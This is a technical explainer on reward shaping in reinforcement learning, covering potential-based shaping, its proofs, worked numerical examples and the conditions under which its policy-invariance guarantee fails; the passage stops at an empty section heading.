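# Whether dense rewards can speed learning without changing what an agent pursues

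## Sparse rewards, dense rewards and three meanings of "the same goal"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* that it resembles work in psychology but differs considerably in the details. A designer chooses a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. In many tasks the natural reward comes only at the end, such as when a robot has finished assembling a part. Agents learn slowly from such sparse rewards, so designers often add smaller ones along the way, which is called reward shaping. These extra rewards make the signal dense, but an agent may learn to collect them and leave the task undone. Since the late 1990s, researchers have developed theory about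 which extra rewards avoid this risk.

### The basic vocabulary

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For example, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, place an agent in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and reward it only when it reaches the bottom right corner. Suppose this reward is 1.

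A state is the situation the agent is in, here its position on the grid. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here move up, down, left or right. The transition probabilities are the chances of reaching each next state after each action. On a slippery grid, for example, a move to the right might succeed eight times in ten and otherwise send the agent in a random direction. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "go right until you meet the wall, then go down".

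The return is the total reward from an attempt, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. The shortest way across the grid takes 38 moves, so with γ = 0.99 the reward at the end contributes 0.99³⁷, or about 0.69, to the return. With γ = 0.9 it contributes only about 0.02, so an agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to distant rewards.

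The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For a policy that heads straight for the corner, the value is 1 in the cell next to the goal and 0.99 in a cell two moves away. The action value, usually written Q, is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. In the cell next to the goal, stepping into the corner has an action value of 1, while stepping away from it has an action value of about 0.98, because the detour adds two moves. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. There can be many optimal policies, so theorists usually speak of the set of them. In this grid, any sequence of 19 moves right and 19 moves down reaches the goal equally fast, and there are about 35 billion such sequences.

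### Why a late reward slows learning

An untrained agent on the grid moves at random and may take a very long time to reach the far corner. Until it does, every attempt has a return of zero, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one move to another. This is the problem of exploration. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a large grid, where a random policy would probably see returns of zero for every state and action it tried. Harutyunyan and colleagues trace the remedy to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted a rat to push a lever. Waiting for the rat to do this unprompted could have taken far too long, so he had to reward any movement toward the lever.

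Reaching the goal once does not end the difficulty. The agent has made hundreds or thousands of moves, and a single number at the end does not identify the ones that helped. This is the problem of credit assignment, and the arithmetic of a common learning rule shows how it arises. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. After each move it receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and picks its next action a′. The algorithm then shifts the estimate in proportion to an error:

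δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If all estimates start at zero and the reward is zero, the error is also zero, and the agent learns nothing from the move. The first arrival at the goal changes only the estimate for the last move. When the agent next enters the cell where that move began and repeats the move, the estimate for the move that led into the cell changes as well. The value therefore spreads back towards the start one move at a time. Refinements of the rule correct the estimates for several earlier moves at once, but they also change nothing until the agent has reached the goal.

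### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known warning about dense rewards comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn both to balance a simulated bicycle and to ride it to a distant goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, they report in a passage that Klassen (2016) reproduces in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

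The reward function made this a sensible thing to do. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 100 metres nearer to a far-off goal, and the agent collects the reward for it. The other half takes it 100 metres back at no charge. The agent can repeat this for as long as it stays upright. (The paths of Randløv's bicycle later supplied the cover design of a standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).)

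Klassen gives an example in which a rider moves along a short line of states and rewards are not discounted. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns -1, so going forward and back again earns 1. The rider can therefore always increase its total reward by making another round trip before finishing.

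Discounting does not remove the trap. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a version of it on their 20 × 20 grid by adding a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, with a discount factor of 0.99. On the direct route, the agent collects 38 bonuses, worth about 32 after discounting. If it moves right and left forever, it collects a bonus on every other move, for a discounted total of about 50. The agent therefore earns more by staying away from the goal, unless the reward there is large enough to make up the difference. They ran 50 trials of 100 attempts each, and the agent with the naive bonus got worse as training went on. It had discovered the loop, and it went to the goal less often as it learned more about its reward.

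Designers often respond with special rules. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent earns part of the goal reward once it comes within 200 metres of its destination, rising to half at 150 metres and all of it at 100. To stop the agent from circling nearby to collect these early rewards, the designers gave each one only once per location, and only while the agent was getting closer. They acknowledge that a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one, so they reported only the rewards for reaching the goal to avoid inflating the scores. During training, however, the agent still had a small incentive to take a longer route.

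### Adding, replacing and spreading

The bicycle's designers added to the task reward, but there are other ways to make a sparse signal dense. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sorts methods by what they do to the original reward. Suppose a task has five steps and gives a reward of 10 at the end. Adding keeps the 10 and gives extra reward along the way. Replacing removes the 10 from training and uses another score instead. Redistributing splits the 10 over the steps, perhaps as 1, 1, 5, 2 and 1, so the total is still 10 but the agent gets a hint about which step mattered.

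The classical guarantee covers only rewards added to the task reward. For some additions, one can prove that the sum has the same optimal policies as the task reward alone. When a substitute replaces the task reward, no such comparison is possible unless someone proves a link between the substitute and the task. According to Bahrpeyma, invariance is undefined without that link. Redistribution has a safeguard because it keeps the total reward fixed, but discounting complicates this. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the fifth step is worth 6.56 at the start, while rewards of 2 on each of the first five steps are worth 8.19. A careless split can therefore favour some ways of doing the task over others even though the undiscounted totals are equal.

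Three more terms describe when an agent receives a reward and where the reward comes from. An outcome reward is given once, for the final result. For example, a program might award 1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

A process reward is a reward for an intermediate step or turn. A teacher who marks each line of a solution supplies process rewards. A model trained to do this marking is called a process reward model.

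A learned reward model is a reward function that an algorithm fits to data, rather than a formula that a designer writes by hand. The data are often comparisons in which a person picks the better of two attempts, and the algorithm fits the model so that preferred attempts tend to score higher.

These terms do not correspond to the division into added, replaced and redistributed rewards. A process reward or a learned model's score can be added to an outcome reward or replace it. The classical guarantee can apply only when the task reward remains part of the sum.

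### What "the same goal" can mean

People who use dense rewards want the agent to pursue the same goal it would without them. "The same goal" can mean the same set of optimal policies, the same ranking of all policies, or the same behavior when training stops.

Most of the theory is about the set of optimal policies. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this set stays the same, a property called policy invariance, when the extra reward is the discounted change in a number assigned to each state. They traced well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack this form. Policy invariance places no condition on suboptimal policies.

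The order of the other policies can also matter a great deal. For example, a task might have three policies whose true returns are 10, 9 and 0, but which earn 10, 1 and 5 under an altered reward. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but an agent that fails to find it and settles for the second best now gets a true return of 0 instead of 9. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that practical algorithms often aren't guaranteed to reach a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies.

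How much the two requirements differ depends on how much the designer knows about the task. For one known task, many changes to the reward keep the optimal policies but change the ranking of the others, as in the example. If an extra reward has to be safe whatever the task reward is, the two requirements are equivalent. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so a safe extra reward must leave every policy optimal. That is possible only if all policies collect the same expected amount of the extra reward. The extra reward then adds the same constant to every policy's return under any task reward, so it cannot change their ranking.

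*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other: adding a reward of the kind Ng and colleagues described, multiplying by a positive constant, and redistributing reward among an action's possible results without changing its expected reward. The paper credits the proof to Skalse and Abate.

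Neither the set of optimal policies nor the ranking of policies determines what a finite training run produces. If the reward on the grid is left unchanged, both stay the same, but an agent whose training stops before it has ever reached the corner still wanders at random. A theorem about the optimum supports a claim about the trained agent only if training comes close to the optimum, which the theorem does not establish.

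Training can also settle on behaviour that nobody intended. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a bonus for keeping near the centre of the lane. The bonus helps a car learn quickly to stay on the road, but combined with safety rewards it can leave the car following slow traffic indefinitely. The survey calls this a local optimum, a behaviour that small changes do not improve even though a better one exists. It also warns that shaping can change how the reward ranks behaviours, which is a separate problem and needs a different fix. The survey still considers shaping effective enough to keep using, with care over the side effects.

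Conversely, an extra reward can change which behaviour is optimal and still leave the agent behaving tolerably. In a second task, Harutyunyan and colleagues had an agent balance a pole on a moving cart. They added a small bonus whenever the agent pushed the cart towards the side where the pole was leaning. A perfectly upright pole earns no bonus, so holding the pole still is optimal in the original task but not with the extra reward. Yet this agent did not fail as badly as the one on the grid, because repeatedly letting the pole lean and correcting it still keeps the pole up, as the task requires.

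## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the optimum unchanged

The bicycle's designers rewarded the agent for moving closer to the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away. The obvious fix is to subtract as much for moving away as the agent earns for moving closer. Klassen applies this to the short line of states where every step has a reward of -1. The designer assigns the states the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, rising towards the goal, and adds the change in this number to the reward for each step. A step forward still earns 2, as it did with the bonus, but a step back now earns -4. Going forward and back again therefore earns -2, the same as without any added guidance.

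Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a theorem that also covers discounting and chance. The number assigned to a state s is its potential, Φ(s). Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward R plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task itself. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. This holds for any transition probabilities, so the designer does not need to know them, and it holds even if the potential is a bad guide to the task. The basic version assumes a potential that stays fixed during training, and in tasks that end, designers conventionally set the potential of the final state to zero.

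Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography over the states. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending, with a small correction for discounting. The term "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object through certain force fields depends only on where the path starts and ends.

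### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later potential except the last. After T steps only two terms remain:

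γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If the attempt goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the attempt ends in a state with potential zero, the first term is zero. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

The action values follow directly. Let the agent start in s, take action a and then follow some policy. Chance may send it along many different paths, but all of them start in s, so the extra reward lowers the return on each by Φ(s). Writing Q′ and V′ for the values with shaping,

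Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in s, so whichever action was best is still best by the same margin. This proves that the optimal policies do not change.

Klassen's slides on the 1999 paper reach the same identity by another route, which looks only one step ahead. Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value of an action is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

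Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the expected value over possible next states, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so Q\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution when the task is discounted, so Q\* − Φ is the optimal action value of the shaped task.

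The identity for V′ holds for every policy. From a given start state s₀, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns stay the same. If the start state is random, every policy's return falls by the average potential of the starting states, as Skalse and colleagues prove. The result therefore also applies to an agent that never finds the best policy. If its policy falls 0.1 short of the best return under the shaped reward, it also falls 0.1 short in the original task.

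### A loop that stops paying

A task with three states, S, B and the goal, illustrates the arithmetic. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. From S, the agent can either enter the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or move to B, from which it can only return to S. The best plan is to enter the goal at once.

A designer who wants the agent to come back from B adds a bare bonus of 0.5 for each return. The agent collects the bonus on the second step of a round trip, so the first trip is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Each further trip starts two steps later and is worth 0.81 times the one before. Looping forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, more than twice the value of the goal.

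If the designer instead uses a potential with Φ(S) = 0.5 and Φ = 0 for B and the goal, returning from B to S adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, nearly as much as the bonus did. But leaving S subtracts 0.5, whichever way the agent goes. A round trip is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095, and repeating it forever is worth −0.095 / 0.19 = −0.5. Entering the goal is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Plan, starting from S | Task reward alone | With the bare bonus | With the potential |
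|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal at once | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One round trip, then the goal | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 2.37 | −0.5 |

With the potential, every plan is worth exactly 0.5 less than under the task reward alone. The bare bonus turns the ranking upside down.

Bahrpeyma points out that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping reward, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop generates none. With discounting, even a complete loop's shaping reward rarely sums to zero. A loop of n steps that begins and ends in s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative. If Φ(S) were −0.5, each round trip would earn 0.095 and looping forever would earn 0.5. But stepping into the goal would immediately earn the same 0.5 in shaping reward, on top of the task reward of 1. The agent can therefore collect shaping reward by looping,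 but never more than it would have collected anyway.

Shaping is only guaranteed to preserve the ranking of plans that start in the same state. Under the task reward, the direct attempt from S is worth 1, and an attempt that goes straight from B to the goal is worth 0.9. Adding the potential lowers the first to 0.5 but leaves the second at 0.9, because Φ(B) is zero. This reversal does no harm to an agent that cannot choose where it starts, but it matters to anyone who compares whole attempts from different starts to infer the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons keep their order in general only if the potential is the same in all starting states.

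### What the necessity claim means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then for some combination of transition probabilities and task reward, adding it makes a suboptimal policy look optimal. A designer who knows nothing about the task therefore has to use a potential to be certain that the addition is safe.

*Calculus on MDPs* gives a short argument for the converse in discounted tasks with bounded rewards. If, for every state, all endless paths from that state collect the same total extra reward, then the extra reward comes from a potential, and the potential of each state is the negative of its total. So if no potential exists, some state has two paths with different totals. In a task where the agent can choose freely between them, different policies can then collect different amounts of the extra reward.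 The case of a zero task reward showed that this cannot happen if the extra reward is safe.

The theorem guarantees only that every other form of shaping reward fails in some task, which may have nothing in common with the one at hand. Bahrpeyma reports that the necessity claim is sometimes taken to mean, more strongly, that all useful shaping rewards must be potential-based. The loop between S and B is a counterexample if the bare bonus stays at 0.5 but the reward at the goal rises from 1 to 3. Entering the goal at once is then worth 3, one round trip followed by the goal is worth 0.45 + 0.81 × 3 = 2.88, and looping forever is still worth 2.37. The bonus is still not potential-based, but it leaves the best plan unchanged, as it does whenever the goal is worth more than about 2.37. A designer has to know these numbers to see that, and they are usually unknown in a task worth training an agent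 on.

*Calculus on MDPs* shows that knowing which moves are possible often gives a designer no more choice of safe extra rewards. The 1999 proof allows for any transition, including jumps between distant states, whereas a designer working on a grid knows that the agent moves one cell at a time. The paper starts from a map of the moves that may be possible and considers every task that uses only those moves. It assumes that the map has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever two different states can follow a state s, there are two different actions that could lead to them, one to each. Under this assumption, an extra reward that is safe for every task on the map, whatever the task's own reward, must still come from a potential. A designer who knows that the task is a grid, but not where the walls are or how slippery the floor is, therefore has no more choice than one who knows nothing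 about how the agent moves. The paper leaves open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

The same paper gives a quick test for rewards that are not potential-based. Under a potential-based reward, all two-step routes with the same start and end must earn the same discounted total, γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start). Harutyunyan and colleagues' naive bonus of 1 for every move right or down fails this test. In the middle of the grid, going right and then left earns 1, while going left and then right earns 0.99, although both routes return to the same cell. A single failure rules out a potential, but passing everywhere guarantees one only on maps where any two moves from the same state can each be followed by one more move that leads to a common state.

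### Other changes that leave behaviour alone

For a single known task, Skalse and colleagues worked out the complete set of rewards that have the same optimal policies as the original. A new reward belongs to the set if someone can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every state and action,

E[new reward + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal in the original task. The numbers Ψ serve as the optimal values under the new reward.

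With the bare bonus and a goal reward of 3, equality for the step into the goal requires Ψ(S) = 3, and equality for the return from B requires Ψ(B) = 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. Wandering from S to B then gives 0.9 × 3.2 = 2.88, which is below 3, so the condition holds. With a goal reward of 1, the same steps give Ψ(S) = 1 and Ψ(B) = 1.4. The condition fails because wandering then gives 1.26, which is above 1.

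This set is far larger than the set of potential-based rewards. For example, a designer can lower the reward for suboptimal actions by any amount. But checking the condition requires knowing which actions are optimal, and someone who knows that has little need to train an agent. Potentials are attractive because a designer can use them without this knowledge.

Potential-based shaping preserves not only the optimal policy but also the behavior of an agent that makes mistakes, with serious ones less often. The standard model of such an agent gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage, defined as Q − V under optimal play, and β sets how strongly the agent favors actions with higher advantage. Shaping subtracts the same potential from Q and V, so the advantage stays the same, and so does the agent's behavior. In state S, for example, the advantage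 of wandering is 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 under the task reward and 0.31 − 0.5 = −0.19 with the potential.

Doubling every reward does not have this property, even though it preserves the ranking of all policies. It also doubles the advantages, so with β = 10 the odds of wandering rather than entering the goal fall from about 0.15 to about 0.02. Skalse and colleagues prove that only two kinds of change, alone or combined, leave this agent's behaviour the same in a fixed environment: potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's expected reward. They prove the same for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

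### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping can help an agent learn even though the extra rewards cancel. Wiewiora explains that, for a common family of algorithms, it has the same effect as giving the agent a set of starting estimates.

Wiewiora compares two agents that use Q-learning. It works like the learning rule in the previous section, except that the error uses the highest estimate in the next state, whichever action the agent picks there:

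δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first agent starts with a table of estimates Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experiences with the same learning rate, corresponding entries in the two tables change by the same amount.

Two moves in the example show why. Let Q₀ be zero and Φ(S) = 0.5. On the move from S to B, the first agent gets a shaping reward of −0.5, so its error is −0.5 + 0 − 0 = −0.5. The second agent gets no shaping reward, but its entry for this move started at 0.5, so its error is 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. On the way back, the first agent gets a shaping reward of 0.45, which is also its error. The second agent's estimate for B is 0, and the discounted value of the better move from S is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its error is 0.45 too. In general, the terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) enter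 the first agent's error through the reward and the second's through its starting table. Wiewiora completes the proof by induction over the moves.

Because the two tables always differ by Φ(s), the agents behave alike under any rule that chooses actions using only the gaps between action values in a state. Such rules include choosing the action with the highest estimated value, choosing that action most of the time and a random one otherwise, and the exponential rule described above. Under any of these rules, two agents with the same history have the same probabilities for their next move.

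Wiewiora extends the result to related algorithms, including ones that correct the estimates for several earlier moves at once. Bahrpeyma warns against applying it to arbitrary learning rules, to neural networks in place of tables, or to agents that act on the absolute size of their estimates. A network has no separate entry for each state that a designer could fill in beforehand, and correcting its estimate for one state changes its estimates for others. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora recommends writing the potential into the table beforehand instead of using shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful in continuous tasks.

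Under this equivalence, a bad potential gives the agent wrong initial estimates that it has to unlearn. How much this slows learning depends on the direction of the error. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the agent has not yet found any reward, and all estimates start at −10. Trying an action moves its estimate towards 0.9 × −10 = −9. The action now looks better than the ones the agent has never tried, so the agent repeats it. If the estimates start at 10, the estimate for an unrewarded action falls towards 9, and the agent tries something new. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on this effect in goal-reaching tasks. When starting values are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they are high enough and actions have predictable results, it grows only polynomially. Both potentials leave the optimal policies unchanged,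 so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### The ideal potential and its drawback

If a potential acts as a first guess at the values of states, the natural choice is the right answer, the optimal value function V\*. Klassen notes that setting Φ = V\* makes the optimal value of every state in the shaped task zero, which would make learning easy. The expected reward for a single step is then

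E[R + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s)

which is the advantage of the action. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. In the example, V\* is 1 in S, 0.9 in B and 0 at the goal. Entering the goal earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, returning from B earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and wandering off to B earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. An agent that cared only about its next reward would make the right choice.

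The drawback is that the learner doesn't know V\*. Anyone who knew it, along with the transitions and rewards, could find the optimal policy by looking one step ahead. Designers therefore have to approximate V\*, and Klassen describes two attempts from the 1999 paper. In the first, an agent crosses a slippery grid and receives a reward of −1 per step, without discounting. A move succeeds eight times in ten, so trying to move towards the goal brings the agent about 0.8 cells closer on average. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a fair estimate of the number of steps remaining, and the negative of that estimate serves as the potential. On a 10 × 10 grid, the corner farthest from the goal is 18 cells away and gets a potential of −22.5. Each cell of progress earns an extra 1.25, so an attempt to move towards the goal has an expected shaped reward of about 0.8 × 1.25 − 1 = 0, as it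 would with the true V\*.

In the second task, the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. The potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed. It rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t when only the goal is left, and each flag adds 0.2t. The state has to record which flags the agent has collected, because otherwise the potential would not be a function of the state.

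*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to estimate how close each state is to the goal, and uses those estimates as potentials. The paper relies on the fact that the ranking of policies stays the same however wrong the estimates are. Bad estimates may still send the agent exploring in the wrong direction for a while.

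## Conditions under which the potential-based guarantee breaks

Potential-based shaping is safe because the agent eventually loses all the potential it has gained. This holds only under certain conditions, and practical setups often break one of them, sometimes without the designer noticing.

### Attempts that end before the agent has paid

Suppose an agent can leave its start state by two exits, both of which end the attempt. Exit 1 gives a reward of 1 and exit 2 gives 0.8, so exit 1 is better. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0 at the start, 0 at exit 1 and 0.5 at exit 2.

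| | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Exit 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 1.25 |

Exit 2 now looks better, although the designer used the correct formula. The agent gained 0.45 on the way out, and the attempt ended before later steps could cancel this gain. If the task continued after exit 2 and the agent stayed in the same state forever, each further step would earn 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05. Discounted back to the start, these losses come to −0.45, so exit 2 would again be worth 0.8.

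*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a starker example, in which one goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. A similar rule, which Grześ had used in an earlier doctoral thesis, sets the shaping reward to zero on the step into the goal. This doesn't work in general, because the potential of the last state before the goal is then never subtracted from the agent's total reward, so the agent would favour routes that approach the goal through a state with high potential.

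With several agents, a terminal potential can create new Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. In another of Grześ's examples, two agents earn 10 if they choose the same action, lose 10 if they choose different ones, and can instead take a safe option worth 9. If the designer gives the state after a mismatch a large enough potential, choosing different actions becomes an equilibrium.

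Training programs usually cut off an attempt after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential has to be zero at this cutoff too. The same grid cell therefore needs one potential during an attempt and another when time runs out. A potential learned from data won't necessarily be zero at the end of an attempt, so Bahrpeyma advises designers to impose the condition explicitly.

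Adding the same constant to every reward is harmless if the task never ends, but it can change what the agent pursues if the task can end. Müller and Kudenko show that adding c is equivalent to using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.9, adding 0.1 per step corresponds to a potential of −1 everywhere. Suppose the agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or enter a goal, which gives 0.5 and ends the attempt. With the constant, entering is worth 0.6 and waiting forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the agent waits. Using the potential and setting it to zero at the goal would prevent this, because the last step would add 0 − (−1) = 1 instead of 0.1. Entering would then be worth 1.5, which is 0.5 more than waiting, as in the original task.

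### Mismatched discounts and unbounded potentials

The middle terms of the sum cancel only if the shaping reward uses the same γ as the agent's return. Suppose a designer leaves γ out and rewards Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the return still uses γ = 0.9. The agent is in a state with potential 2, next to a goal with potential 0 and a reward of 1. Waiting earns 0 because the potential doesn't change, while entering the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent does best to wait forever. With γ included, each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, for a discounted total of −2 over an endless wait. Entering the goal still earns −1, so it is better by 1, just as it is without shaping.

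If the shaping reward uses a factor γ′ instead of γ, the agent receives an additional (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′) on every transition to a state s′. When γ′ exceeds γ and potentials are positive, this rewards the agent for staying in high-potential states.

Potentials also have to be bounded, because otherwise the last term of the sum may never shrink to zero. Suppose cell n of an endless corridor has a potential of 1/0.9ⁿ, and γ = 0.9. Each step forward then earns a shaping reward of exactly zero, so walking forever has a total reward of 0. Going straight from cell 0 into a goal worth 0.5 subtracts the cell's potential of 1, which leaves −0.5. Shaping therefore makes walking forever look better than reaching the goal. A fixed potential on a finite set of states is always bounded. For potentials that change during training, Bahrpeyma notes that a task without an end needs one bound that holds for all states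 at all times.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Advisers often know which action is good in a situation, without knowing how promising each state is. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on both the state and the action. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum telescopes as before, but the action value is now Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the offset can differ between actions in the same state.

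Suppose that going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.7. A designer who favours left gives it a potential of 0.8 and gives right a potential of 0. The shaped values converge to 0.2 for left and 0.7 for right, so an agent that picks the action with the higher shaped value goes right, even though left is better. To correct this, the agent has to pick the action with the highest Q′ + Φ, the shaped value plus the potential. It then compares 0.2 + 0.8 with 0.7 + 0 and goes left. The guarantee therefore requires the designer to change how the agent chooses actions as well as the reward.

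### The attempt to convert arbitrary advice

Potentials over actions are still an awkward way to express advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice is lost. They wanted to let the expert specify any reward function, such as 1 for every move right or down, and have an algorithm find a potential that produces it.

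Harutyunyan and colleagues' algorithm trains a second value function, Φ, alongside the agent's own. Φ estimates the discounted total of future advice rewards, with the sign reversed, and the algorithm uses its latest estimates as the potential. If the advice reward is 1 on every move and γ is 0.9, Φ settles at −10 everywhere. The shaping reward is then 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1, the same as the advice reward. When outcomes are random, the two are equal on average. They argued that the action values are offset by Φ₀, the potential at the start of training, so the agent would have nothing to add back if Φ started at zero. On the 20 × 20 grid, where the agent had learned to loop when given the bare bonus, the converted advice sped up learning considerably.

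These claims are hard to reconcile. Once Φ has settled, the agent on average receives the same advice reward as before, and that reward makes looping optimal on the grid. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), a correction that Harutyunyan co-authored, traced the problem to the offset. When the agent chooses an action at step t, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the current potential. Φ₀ is therefore the right offset only for the agent's first move. Once Φ has learned the advice, the offset differs between actions, and an agent that ignores it can choose wrongly.

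Behboudian and colleagues saw the same speed-up as the original experiments, which had included only good advice. They then tested bad advice on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser that gave a reward of 1 for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent with converted advice didn't settle on the best route. Raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. An agent that added the current Φ_t back when choosing actions did find the best route.

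With the corrected method, however, good advice made learning slower than no advice. When advice is always positive, Φ starts at zero and becomes more and more negative. The agent receives its shaping rewards while Φ is only slightly negative, but adds the latest, more negative value when choosing an action. The correction therefore overshoots and discourages the actions the adviser recommended.

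Their solution, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

In PIES, the weight ξ on the advice starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each attempt until it reaches zero. The advice then has no influence, and the agent can still converge to the best policy. PIES found the best route on the small grid despite the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than an unaided agent on both the large grid and the pole-balancing task.

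C is hard to choose because the best value depends on the quality of the advice, which a designer usually doesn't know beforehand. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues got the best results with C = 5 for the bad adviser and C = 50 for the good one, so bad advice had to fade ten times as fast. The guarantee also requires enough training after the advice has gone.

### Potentials that change during training

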